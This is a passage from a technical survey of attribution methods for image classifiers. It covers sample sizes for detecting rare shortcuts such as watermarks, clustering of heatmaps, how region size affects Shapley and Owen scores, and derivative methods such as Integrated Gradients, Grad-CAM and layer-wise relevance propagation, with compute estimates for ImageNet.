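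It is better to average a quantity that means the same thing in every image. PASCAL VOC includes boxes drawn around the objects, so Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the mean positive attribution outside the box by the mean inside it to measure reliance on context in each image. They used this ratio to confirm that the classifier with the source-tag fault relied on context much more than a neural network did. The √n rule applies to this kind of ratio, so a few hundred images per class would give a fair estimate.

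### Looking for rare faults

Averages hide rare faults. If a watermark affects one image in a thousand, it adds only a thousandth of its score to the mean. Researchers can find it only if their sample includes affected images.

If a share p of the images contain the pattern, n random images all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

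| Share of images with the pattern | Images for a 95% chance of one case | Images to expect 30 cases | Time for 30 cases, at 2,440 masked copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 150 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 3,000 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30,000 | 20 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300,000 | 8.5 days |

The number of images needed depends on whether p is a share of one class or of the whole dataset. A fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so a random sample of 14 horse pictures would probably include one. If a fifth of the images in one unknown ImageNet class had such a tag, they would make up 0.02% of the dataset, and a random sample would need about 15,000 images for a similar chance of including one.

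The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from finding no fault. Someone who studies 3,000 maps without finding a fault can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one image in a thousand, and only if they would have recognised it. According to Delzer and Bender, heatmaps for individual predictions cannot establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts.

An attribution map may not reveal a shortcut in every image where the model uses it. If the maps reveal it half the time, the effective share is p/2 and the sample must double. Noise can also hide a shortcut. In the garbage-truck example, a single random order is equally likely to give the watermark a score of 1 or 4, so in half of such pictures the watermark would look no more important than the street. With only a handful of affected images, averaging removes little of this noise.

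The table has a column for 30 cases because one strange map is hard to interpret, whereas a group of similar ones suggests a cause. Thirty is a rule of thumb, but clustering gives it some support. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each map to its k most similar maps, with k set to log n. For 30,000 images, k is about 10, so a map in a group of 30 can have all its neighbours within that group. In a sample of 3,000, a fault that produced those 30 maps would produce about three, and k would be 8, so most of each map's links would be to unrelated maps.

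### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis, the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, starts by computing an attribution map for every image in a class. It then shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores in each cell, and links similar maps into a network. From the network it builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian. If the maps fall into completely separate groups, this matrix has one zero eigenvalue for each group. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump, and then examines the groups.

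For the horse pictures, this gave four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The last two contained the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour, so it did not isolate the tag, which covers very few pixels.

At the assumed rate, layer-wise relevance propagation would take about 30 seconds to map one class in each of the 9,963 PASCAL VOC photographs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that the clustering works with maps from any attribution method, including methods that hide parts of the image, though these take far longer to run. Very fine maps are unnecessary, because Lapuschkin and colleagues got qualitatively the same results on grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

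Comparing the maps also takes time. ImageNet has about 820 billion pairs of images, but only about 820 million pairs within the same class. Anders and colleagues clustered within classes, which avoids nearly all of the comparisons and still suits the purpose because a shortcut is usually tied to a class. Their main problem was the manual work. Lapuschkin and colleagues had read the eigenvalues by eye for 20 classes, which would be tedious for 1,000. Anders and colleagues replaced this step with a ranking based on a separability score, which measures how far apart the clusters lie relative to the spread within them.

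The top of the ranking included "laptop", where one cluster held near copies of a single picture, with the same laptop rendered from the same angle on a white background and only the pattern on the lid changing. In "mountain bike", the researchers found a distinctive grey border with a watermark.

Researchers can more easily judge how much such a search misses when they plant the fault themselves. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST, tinting a fifth of the images of a different digit for each. The separability score was high for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8 it was close to zero, although that network often mistook other tinted digits for an 8. Some low scores were correct, since the networks for 2 and 4 had hardly learned the colour. Still, the method can miss a fault in 20% of a class even when every image has a map, and explaining more images does not fix this.

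A high score can also come from something harmless, so a person still has to decide which clusters are faults. For the class "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score, out of 32, contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed bare male torsos, which the network was using as evidence for the class.

### Segment Attribution Tables

Clustering compares maps position by position, so it has part of the alignment problem too. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that a watermark whose position varies between images would produce a separate cluster for each position. The two source-tag clusters among the horse images suggest they are right.

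The Segment Attribution Table instead averages attributions by segment name. A second model divides each image into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The table lists the mean attribution inside each segment, ignoring its sign, and ranks the segments. Averaging the tables over many images then combines the values for eyes, wherever they are in each image.

Hinns and Martens used 100 images each for the ImageNet classes Chihuahua, fire truck and zebra, with 12 segment names per class. ChatGPT proposed the names, and the researchers edited them. For Chihuahuas, the most influential segments were all parts of the face, and the eyes ranked first. Computing attribution maps for 100 images takes under a second with a backward pass and four minutes with 2,440 masked copies per image. At 100 images per class, the masked copies would take 2.8 days for all 1,000 classes. The segmentation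 model would also have to run on every image. People would have to choose the segment names and, as Hinns and Martens did, discard mislabelled and ambiguous pictures.

To test the tables on a known shortcut, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training images had one, but test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. At 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points, though the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average among the segments.

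This is good evidence that the tables can measure a shortcut before it affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that they can discover one. The researchers had added the watermarks themselves, so they knew to include "watermark" in the list of names, and every test image used for the tables had one. In a real search, the sample has to contain affected images, and either somebody has to think of the name or the segmentation model has to pick out the object unprompted. Hinns and Martens' default average can also hide a rare watermark, because it ranks a segment last in every image where it does not appear. They therefore also report the average over only those images that contain the segment.

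### How much people can read

Someone has to look at the maps, which can take longer than computing them. At ten seconds per map, 3,000 maps take a little over eight hours. All of ImageNet would take about 3,560 hours, or roughly two working years, while backward passes can produce the maps in 64 minutes. People reading maps at that pace also miss things, as happened with the aeroplane padding.

Reviewers can inspect fewer heatmaps by judging patterns instead of individual images. For each class in ImageNet, Singla and colleagues picked the five neurons in a network's second-to-last layer that best predicted the class. Crowd workers saw heatmaps of the five images that activated each neuron most strongly and decided whether the highlighted area was part of the object. Across 1,000 classes, they reviewed 25,000 images, about 2% of the training set. Five workers voted on each pairing of class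 and neuron, and the majority judged 630 of the 5,000 pairings to be spurious, meaning that the neuron responded to a separate object or the background. These pairings were spread over 357 classes.

The researchers ran a second round to check whether a claim based on five images held for hundreds. For each pairing, they took the 260 images of the class with the strongest activation and showed workers heatmaps for 15 of them. A majority of workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing for 96% of the genuine pairings, but only 87% of the spurious ones. The extrapolation was therefore less reliable for spurious pairings, which matter most to someone looking for faults.

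Once people have labelled the neurons, finding the patterns those neurons cover doesn't require a random search. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the images in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious neurons. This takes one forward pass per image, or 21 minutes for the training set at the assumed rate. Images without the usual cue, such as otters on dry land, fall at the bottom of the list, so they are quick to find however rare they are. All 89 models in the study were less accurate on such images. However, five neurons per class can cover only the most prominent patterns, which are unlikely to include a watermark on one image in a thousand.

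The time people have to study attribution maps also limits how many accurate ones are worth computing for inspection. A person who can study 3,000 maps in a day needs only 3,000 accurate ones, which take two hours to compute at 2,440 masked copies per image. The other images need maps only for sorting and clustering, and one backward pass per image may be enough for that.

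## Choosing what size of region to score

For the images that do need accurate maps, scoring fewer players reduces the computation. Most published Shapley attributions for images score regions instead of single features. For example, *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides a photograph into 247 regions, and the VeriSHAP experiment scored 64 squares of each digit. The 14 × 14 grid in the compute estimates has 196 players, 768 times fewer than the 150,528 features.

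Grouping gives each region a single score, so the map cannot show whether the classifier used an animal's eye or the fur next to it when both are in the same square. Scores from different groupings are also not directly comparable.

### How grouping changes the scores

Suppose a small mark consists of three pixels, a, b and c. The logit is 6 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values depend on which pixels share a region:

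| Players | Scores |
|---|---|
| a, b and c separately | 2, 2 and 2 |
| a and b together, c alone | 3 and 3 |
| a alone, b and c together | 3 and 3 |

In the second row, the logit rises only when both regions are visible, so they share the 6 equally. The region containing a and b scores 3, although the two pixels' individual scores add up to 4. Pixel c's score rises from 2 to 3, even though the picture and the classifier haven't changed.

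Any value function is a constant plus a sum of positive and negative effects, each of which occurs only when every player in a particular set is present. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the players in its set. Suppose a classifier responds to a watermark only when ten particular pixels are visible, and a grid line leaves nine of them in one square and one in the next. Scoring pixels gives the nine in the first square 90% of the effect in total, while scoring squares gives each square half, even though the second is almost all background.

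Adding up the scores from a fine grid only approximates the scores for a coarser one. The two results agree if every effect stays within one region of the coarser grid, or if no effect involves more than two pixels. They will usually differ, because image classifiers respond to shapes made up of many pixels.

### Grids, superpixels and objects

A square grid takes no computing and gives every image the same regions, which suits clustering and other comparisons by position. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), coarse grids favour evidence spread over much of the image, while fine grids may capture local evidence better but add noise. Because a grid does not depend on the content of the picture, its lines often cut through objects.

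Superpixels are regions that follow colour boundaries. They became common through LIME, a 2016 method that hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. SLIC is a popular way to make them. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as clustering in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the regions settle. This produces compact regions of roughly equal size.

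LIME's default is Quickshift, which uses the same five dimensions but groups pixels around dense clusters. In tests on biological images, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that an older algorithm beat Quickshift by about 33%, and that tuning Quickshift's settings improved its result by about 37%. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested many combinations of segmentation, masking and scoring rules. Segmentation significantly affected the paper's quality measure, while the rule for turning outputs into scores had little effect, even though researchers pay far more attention to it.

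Colour is only a rough guide to which pixels belong together, and *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that a single superpixel sometimes contains different objects. A network trained to segment images can do better. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) used one to supply regions for LIME and compared eight runs on a picture of a gorilla. The gorilla formed one clear segment, and its score varied less between runs than it did with older algorithms. Watershed, one of the older algorithms, was also fairly stable, but only because most of its segments were very large.

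In video, a whole frame can be a natural unit to score. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) scored frames and words as players for six models that answer questions about videos, using between 10 and 180 frames. At 224 × 224 pixels, 180 frames would contain about 27 million features if each color value were scored separately. Even with whole frames as players, the computation was so slow that Pollard and Wray used only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

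Their results also show that the number of players affects comparisons. For the model with 180 frames, the video as a whole contributed strongly to the answers, but the average frame contributed much less than the average word. Someone comparing groups of different sizes should therefore report both the total and the average.

### Dividing scores down a tree

A fixed set of regions has to be fine enough everywhere to capture the smallest important detail, even in an empty sky. Hierarchical methods start with large regions and divide only some of them. The regions form a tree, with the whole image at the root and each region's parts directly below it, possibly down to single pixels.

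The usual score for such a tree is the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It divides the total among the largest groups first, then divides each group's share among its members. In the garbage-truck example, if the truck and the watermark form one group and the street is on its own, revealing the group first raises the logit from 2 to 9, and revealing it after the street raises the logit from 2 to 10. The group gets the average of these two increases, 7.5, and the street gets the remaining 0.5.

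The next step divides the 7.5 between the truck and the watermark. Whether or not the street is visible, the watermark adds 4 if it appears before the truck and 1 if it appears after. Its score is the average, 2.5, which leaves 5 for the truck. These are also the Shapley values, because no effect in this example depends on all three regions together. The two methods differ in the three-pixel example, where grouping a with b gives Owen values of 1.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 3 for c, while the Shapley value of each pixel is 2.

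Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a general rule for trees in which every division has two parts. Let T be a region, and let Q be the pixels outside it that are currently visible. If T divides into T₁ and T₂, and pixel i lies in T₁, then its score is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1) .$$

The two terms cover the cases in which the other half of T is hidden and visible. If T has no further divisions, its pixels share the change equally:

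$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \frac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|} .$$

The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty. It needs fewer evaluations because regions in other branches appear only as whole blocks. If the truck and the street are separate branches, for example, it never needs a masked copy that shows only part of each.

The full calculation still takes many evaluations. Each extra level doubles both the number of regions to divide and the number of combinations of visible and hidden blocks around each region, so the number of evaluations roughly quadruples. A balanced tree with 256 regions at the bottom takes about 43,700 evaluations per image. At 1,000 evaluations a second, the ImageNet training set would take 1.8 years.

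#### Spending evaluations where the output changes

Programs avoid most of this computation by dividing regions selectively. Rashid and colleagues' method repeatedly divides the region with the highest total score, using two evaluations each time, until it reaches a preset limit. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP library works in much the same way. If revealing a patch of sky barely changes the logit, the patch scores close to zero and stays whole, which saves the evaluations its parts would have needed. When the program reaches the limit, it spreads the score of each undivided region evenly over its pixels.

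A region can be relevant even if its score is near zero. If one part raises the logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the total is zero. The program may then never divide the region, in which case neither effect will appear on the map.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) saves more computation by making a stronger assumption. Its method, h-Shap, divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values from 16 masked copies. It then divides only the quadrants that score above a threshold. Everything outside the current region stays hidden, so the number of combinations does not grow with depth. If k of the n smallest regions matter, the method takes at most 16k log₄ n evaluations, which is 640 when ten of 256 regions matter.

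h-Shap assumes that one relevant region is enough for a positive answer. This holds for a classifier that detects malaria in blood smears, because a single infected cell makes the whole image positive. When the assumption holds, h-Shap returns exact Shapley values. In tests on geometric shapes, blood smears and traffic lights, it was one to two orders of magnitude faster than other Shapley-based methods and located the targets more accurately. A classifier that recognised a kitchen only from a stove and a sink together would violate the assumption. If the stove and the sink were in different quadrants, neither would receive any score after the first division.

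### Trees that follow the picture

The SHAP library's tree halves each rectangle along its longer side, whatever the picture shows, so an object that lies across several dividing lines takes many divisions to isolate. ShapBPT, Rashid and colleagues' method, builds its tree from the image instead.

It begins with every pixel as a separate region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

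$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}} ,$$

where each quantity describes the merged region and the first term sums the squared ranges of the three colours. Similar colours thus merge early, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. A 224 × 224 image takes 50,175 merges but no model evaluations. In a test on 100 images, removing the colour term reduced the best overlap with the object by 24%, while removing the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

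Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with the rectangular one at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. Their seven experiments covered photographs from ImageNet-S₅₀, a subset of ImageNet with outlined objects, as well as object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. Two measures tracked the model's output as pixels appeared or disappeared in order of their scores, and two measured the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the object's outline. ShapBPT generally did better, and 100 evaluations were enough for it to beat most competing methods. In the ordinary ImageNet experiment, however, the rectangular tree did slightly better on the measure where pixels appeared.

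The overlap measures favor maps that follow objects, so a correct map of a classifier that relied on a watermark would score poorly. One experiment avoids this problem by replacing the classifier with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels, so the right answer is known. ShapBPT beat the rectangular tree at every budget in this experiment, but the formula is an easy case because it contains no interactions between pixels.

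Twenty graduate students also ranked four kinds of map for four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings, compared with 33% for Grad-CAM (a fast method that uses derivatives), 10% for LIME and 6% for the rectangular tree. They liked its crisp, clean regions, which make the maps easier to read but are weak evidence that the scores are right.

On ImageNet, 100 evaluations per image would take a day and a half, and 1,000 would take 15 days, plus the time to build the trees. Outlines from a segmentation model might improve the trees further. Rashid and colleagues considered Segment Anything, a general-purpose model, but its masks overlap and are not nested, so they do not form a tree without additional processing.

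*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the classifier itself to build the tree. An edge detector supplies the smallest segments. The method then runs the classifier on each segment with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbours that produce similar outputs. It usually reaches the whole image within four or five levels. The tree is meant to ensure that if the classifier recognises a dog in one segment, it also recognises a dog in every larger region that contains the segment. The proof that it does so assumes that the output for a merged region is about the average of the outputs for its parts, which may not hold for a nonlinear network.

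Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on five image datasets, including brain scans, faces and ImageNet-S₅₀, and on one table of census data. They report running times rather than evaluation budgets. For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet-S₅₀, the results were:

| Method | Mean overlap with object | Agreement with bounding box | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.278 | 0.615 | 3.65 |
| h-Shap | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.48 |
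| O-Shap | 0.338 | 0.471 | 2.52 |

O-Shap followed the outlines best but came last of the three on bounding boxes. It would take 37 days to explain all of ImageNet, compared with 7 days for h-Shap on the same graphics card. The evidence that O-Shap's segmentation beats the rectangular tree and SLIC is weaker than the evidence for ShapBPT, because it consists mainly of example heatmaps.

### When regions give misleading maps

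A region can be too small for the classifier to recognise the object in it. When Teneggi and colleagues reduced the smallest region to 5 × 5 pixels, h-Shap's map of an infected cell stopped making sense for this reason. They suggest running the method at decreasing sizes to find the size at which this happens. An object can also lie across the border between quadrants. Shifting the grid, repeating the calculation and averaging the maps reduces this problem, but each shift adds a full run.

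The best size depends on the classifier as well as the picture. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided each ImageNet picture into 64 superpixels and compared two searches for the most influential ones. The first search began with groups of superpixels and the second with individual superpixels. They then restored the regions in order of importance and averaged the score for the correct class. On one network, the average was 0.704 for the first search and 0.685 for the second. On another, the second search scored higher, with 0.848 against 0.839. These differences are small, but they don't support a single best size for all models.

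Large regions can hide a small decisive detail. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a classifier of scanned documents, comparing SLIC superpixels with boxes that character-recognition software drew around each piece of text. Earlier research had shown that such classifiers often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the code with the blank paper around it.

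Repeating a calculation with the same regions does not reveal this kind of error. Telnoff and colleagues measured how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 for Quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a plain 4 × 4 grid. The grid was the most stable because it had only 16 regions to estimate, but the text boxes were better at finding the regions that restored the classifier's prediction. When they filled the space around the text boxes with a fine grid, agreement fell to 0.62, below that of SLIC.

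The choice of regions can affect conclusions about a whole dataset less than it affects single maps. Achara and colleagues tested whether a hair-colour classifier was using signs of a person's gender. They averaged existing attribution maps within regions, ranked the regions across the dataset, and compared the ranking with that of a network trained to predict gender, correcting for the ranking of a classifier trained on balanced data. With one network design, the resulting correlation was 0.96 or 0.97 for grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 and for 64 and 256 superpixels.

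To make superpixels comparable between images, they averaged the edges of all the test images and ran SLIC once on the result. This works only when the images are roughly aligned, like cropped faces or chest X-rays, and would not suit ImageNet. They recommend reporting results for both coarse and fine regions. This took them almost no extra computing because they divided up maps they had already computed, but with masking, each new set of regions needs its own evaluations.

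### Matching the regions to the question

Regions should be no larger than the smallest detail that could change the conclusion. Finding watermarks requires regions about as small as a watermark, while checking whether a classifier relies on backgrounds allows much larger ones. The budget limits how small the regions can be. The table below shows the options for a 224 × 224 image, with the time one random order takes on the ImageNet training set and the number of orders that fit into 2,000 evaluations per image.

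| Grid | Pixels per region | Players | One order, all of ImageNet | Orders within 2,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 56 × 56 | 16 | 6 hours | 124 |
| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 49 | 18 hours | 40 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 196 | 2.9 days | 10 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 784 | 12 days | 2 |
| Single pixels | 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 2.0 years | none |

With a fixed amount of compute, halving the side of the squares leaves about a quarter as many orders to average over, so each score is noisier. Each score also tends to be smaller, because more regions share the same total. A 28 × 28 grid with two orders per image may therefore show less real detail than a 14 × 14 grid with ten.

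For a search across many images, a fixed grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 is a sensible start because the maps can be clustered directly. For the few thousand images that people will study, a tree of regions that follows each image's content can show finer detail where the score is high. Computing 3,000 such maps takes 50 minutes at 1,000 evaluations each. Text boxes suit scanned pages, and anatomical regions suit aligned medical images if an atlas exists.

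A surprising map is worth recomputing before relying on it, once on a grid shifted by half a square and once with smaller squares. If two neighbouring squares have nearly equal high scores and the shift combines them into one, the original grid probably split a single object. If a strong score disappears with smaller squares, the classifier may need the whole object. On 100 images, two extra runs at 2,440 masked copies each take about eight minutes.

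## Using derivatives when the model's internals are available

Derivatives can give every feature its own score without extra compute, so the size of the regions matters much less. Backward passes can compute these scores for all of ImageNet in about an hour, which makes derivatives the usual choice for large image datasets. They work only if every step from the input to the logit is differentiable.

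### Why one backward pass covers every feature

A network with two features, two hidden units and one logit is enough to show how the calculation works. Let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + 3h_2 ,$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are 4 and 1, and the logit is 11.

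Reverse-mode differentiation, the algorithm behind the backward pass, starts at the logit and works back to the input. A small increase in h₁ raises the logit by twice that increase, and a small increase in h₂ raises it by three times that increase. Both units are active, so small changes pass through them unaltered. Feature x₁ enters both units with weight 1, so the logit's derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. Feature x₂ enters them with weights 1 and −2, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −4.

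Like the forward pass, the backward pass uses each first-layer weight in one multiplication, so going from two features to 150,528 increases the work in both passes by the same factor. The backward pass saves work by first computing how strongly each hidden unit affects the logit, then reusing that number for every feature that feeds into the unit.

In *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (1983), Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved that, for a function built from the four arithmetic operations, computing the function and all its partial derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, however many inputs it has. Andreas Griewank later put the limit at about five times, counting every operation.

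In a neural network, the derivatives with respect to the input usually take about as much computation as one forward pass. Training also needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, which take about as much again. Attribution can skip the weight derivatives, so counting its backward pass as two forward passes is a conservative estimate.

One backward pass can also compute the derivatives for a whole batch of images. The software adds the logits of, say, 64 images and differentiates the total. Each logit depends only on its own image, so each image still gets its own derivatives.

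### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient, often called a saliency map, gives feature i the score ∂f/∂x_i, which is the slope of the output with respect to that feature rather than the feature's contribution. Multiplying the slope by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the feature and its baseline value, estimates the contribution. The estimate is exact for a linear model.

In a nonlinear network, a feature's derivative can be zero even when the feature affects the output. Suppose a logit rises from 0 to 1 as a feature increases from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Increasing the feature from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the logit by 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero. Researchers call this saturation, and *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) presents it as the problem Integrated Gradients was meant to fix.

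Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

With a black baseline, the images along the line are copies of the photograph that get steadily brighter. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

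Software replaces the integral with a sum over K points, called steps. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Sarpong and Commey say 20 to 300 steps is typical. Using 200 steps takes 600 evaluations per image, or 8.9 days for ImageNet.

#### Checking the sum

The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because the slopes of all the features together give the logit's rate of change along the line. A sum over too few points misses this total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error from integrating that combined rate numerically. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding steps until the scores sum to within 5% of f(x) − f(x′).

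The check adds almost no computation, since it needs only the logits at the two ends of the line. On a large dataset, it makes sense to start with few steps, check every image and rerun only those that fail. But passing the check does not prove the individual scores are accurate. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that positive and negative errors can partly cancel in the sum, so the true error is at least as large as the error the check measures.

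#### Relation to the Shapley value

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on financial forecasts, notes that Integrated Gradients computes the Aumann–Shapley value rather than the Shapley value over subsets. The Aumann–Shapley value is the version for players who can take part to any degree, and it raises all of them from absent to present at the same rate.

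Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree if the logit is a sum of terms, each of which is either a function of one feature or a product of different features. In a product of three features with a zero baseline, for example, both give each feature a third of the effect. For x₁²x₂, however, Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the effect to x₁ and a third to x₂, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Deep networks contain many effects like this, and adding integration steps does not remove the difference.

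Integrated Gradients has one convenience that the Shapley value lacks. If all the pixels in a region brighten together, the region's score equals the sum of its pixels' scores. If the logit in the earlier three-pixel example is 6abc, with each pixel at 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the region containing a and b a score of 4, while its Shapley value is 3. Users of Integrated Gradients can therefore choose regions after computing the pixel scores, and try several sizes, without running the classifier again.

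### Getting by with fewer steps

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports a measured time of 1.586 milliseconds per step for the network ResNet-101 on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At 200 steps, that is 0.32 seconds per image and 4.7 days for ImageNet.

Variants that follow other paths can be much slower. Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the image, took about six times as long per step, or 28 days for ImageNet. Guided IG took about 20 times as long, or 94 days. It chooses each point using the gradient at the previous one, so the processor cannot work on the points of one path in parallel.

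Computation falls in proportion to the number of steps, and Swain and Singhi tried to use fewer steps by placing the points better. They measured how fast the gradients change along the path for 200 images, then chose one set of points for the whole dataset, with more points where the gradients change quickly. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, this happens about a tenth of the way from black to the full image, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

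The test used the Inception-v3 network on roughly 40,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the average gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, as a share of that change.

| Method | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, even spacing | 71% | 37% | 17% | 6.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, chosen points | 40% | 22% | 12% | 6.5% |
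| Blur IG, even spacing | 89% | 55% | 27% | 11% |
| Blur IG, chosen points | 27% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The paper's advertised fourfold reduction in points holds for Blur IG, where 16 chosen points do as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, the reduction is less than twofold and almost disappears by 128 points. At 128 points, the average error is still above the recommended 5%, and processing ImageNet takes 5.7 days.

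Newer papers have mostly tried to improve the maps without reducing the number of steps. Both Myana and colleagues and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) use 200 steps. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) reduces the number by finding a "featureless" baseline for the model, and reports consistent maps with 1, 15 or 30 steps. Its evidence is a visual comparison of the maps, which is weaker than an error measurement.

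*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over many baselines along the line from the original baseline to the image, which gives more weight to gradients near the image. Computing this weighted average directly converges faster than drawing the baselines at random, but no faster than ordinary Integrated Gradients. The method also cuts the variance from noisy gradients to a third, which reduces the standard deviation to 58% of its former size. But it halves the scores of a linear model, so in the paper's linear test the noise is about 15% greater relative to the scores than with ordinary Integrated Gradients.

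### Other derivative methods

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Myana and colleagues use 50 copies with 10% noise, which takes 150 evaluations per image. The average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, so it loses some fine structure along with the noise. The same averaging works for other methods but multiplies the computation they need. Smoothing 200-step Integrated Gradients over 50 copies takes 10,000 forward and backward passes per image.

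**Grad-CAM** works in a late layer of a convolutional network, where the picture has shrunk to a coarse grid with many channels. Writing A^k for the grid of values in channel k and Z for the number of cells, the map is

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A^k\Bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. For many networks that take 224 × 224 pixel images, the map has only 7 × 7 cells before enlargement. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map may not distinguish a small watermark from its surroundings. The outer ReLU also discards evidence against the class.

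Grad-CAM takes little more computation than one forward pass because its backward pass stops at the chosen layer. In networks that finish by averaging each channel and applying one layer of weights, such as ResNet-50, the derivatives are those weights divided by 49. Maps for all 1,000 classes then take about 100 million extra multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the forward pass. *SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum et al., 2025) warns that Grad-CAM and its relatives often perform poorly on transformers.

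**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, which produced the maps for the horse photographs, divides each unit's relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j. The calculation starts by setting the output's relevance to the logit. In practice, researchers add a small constant to the denominator or use different rules in different layers. Each new type of layer needs its own rule, and Naouar and colleagues note that skip connections and attention layers made early versions unstable on transformers. Later versions have special rules for them.

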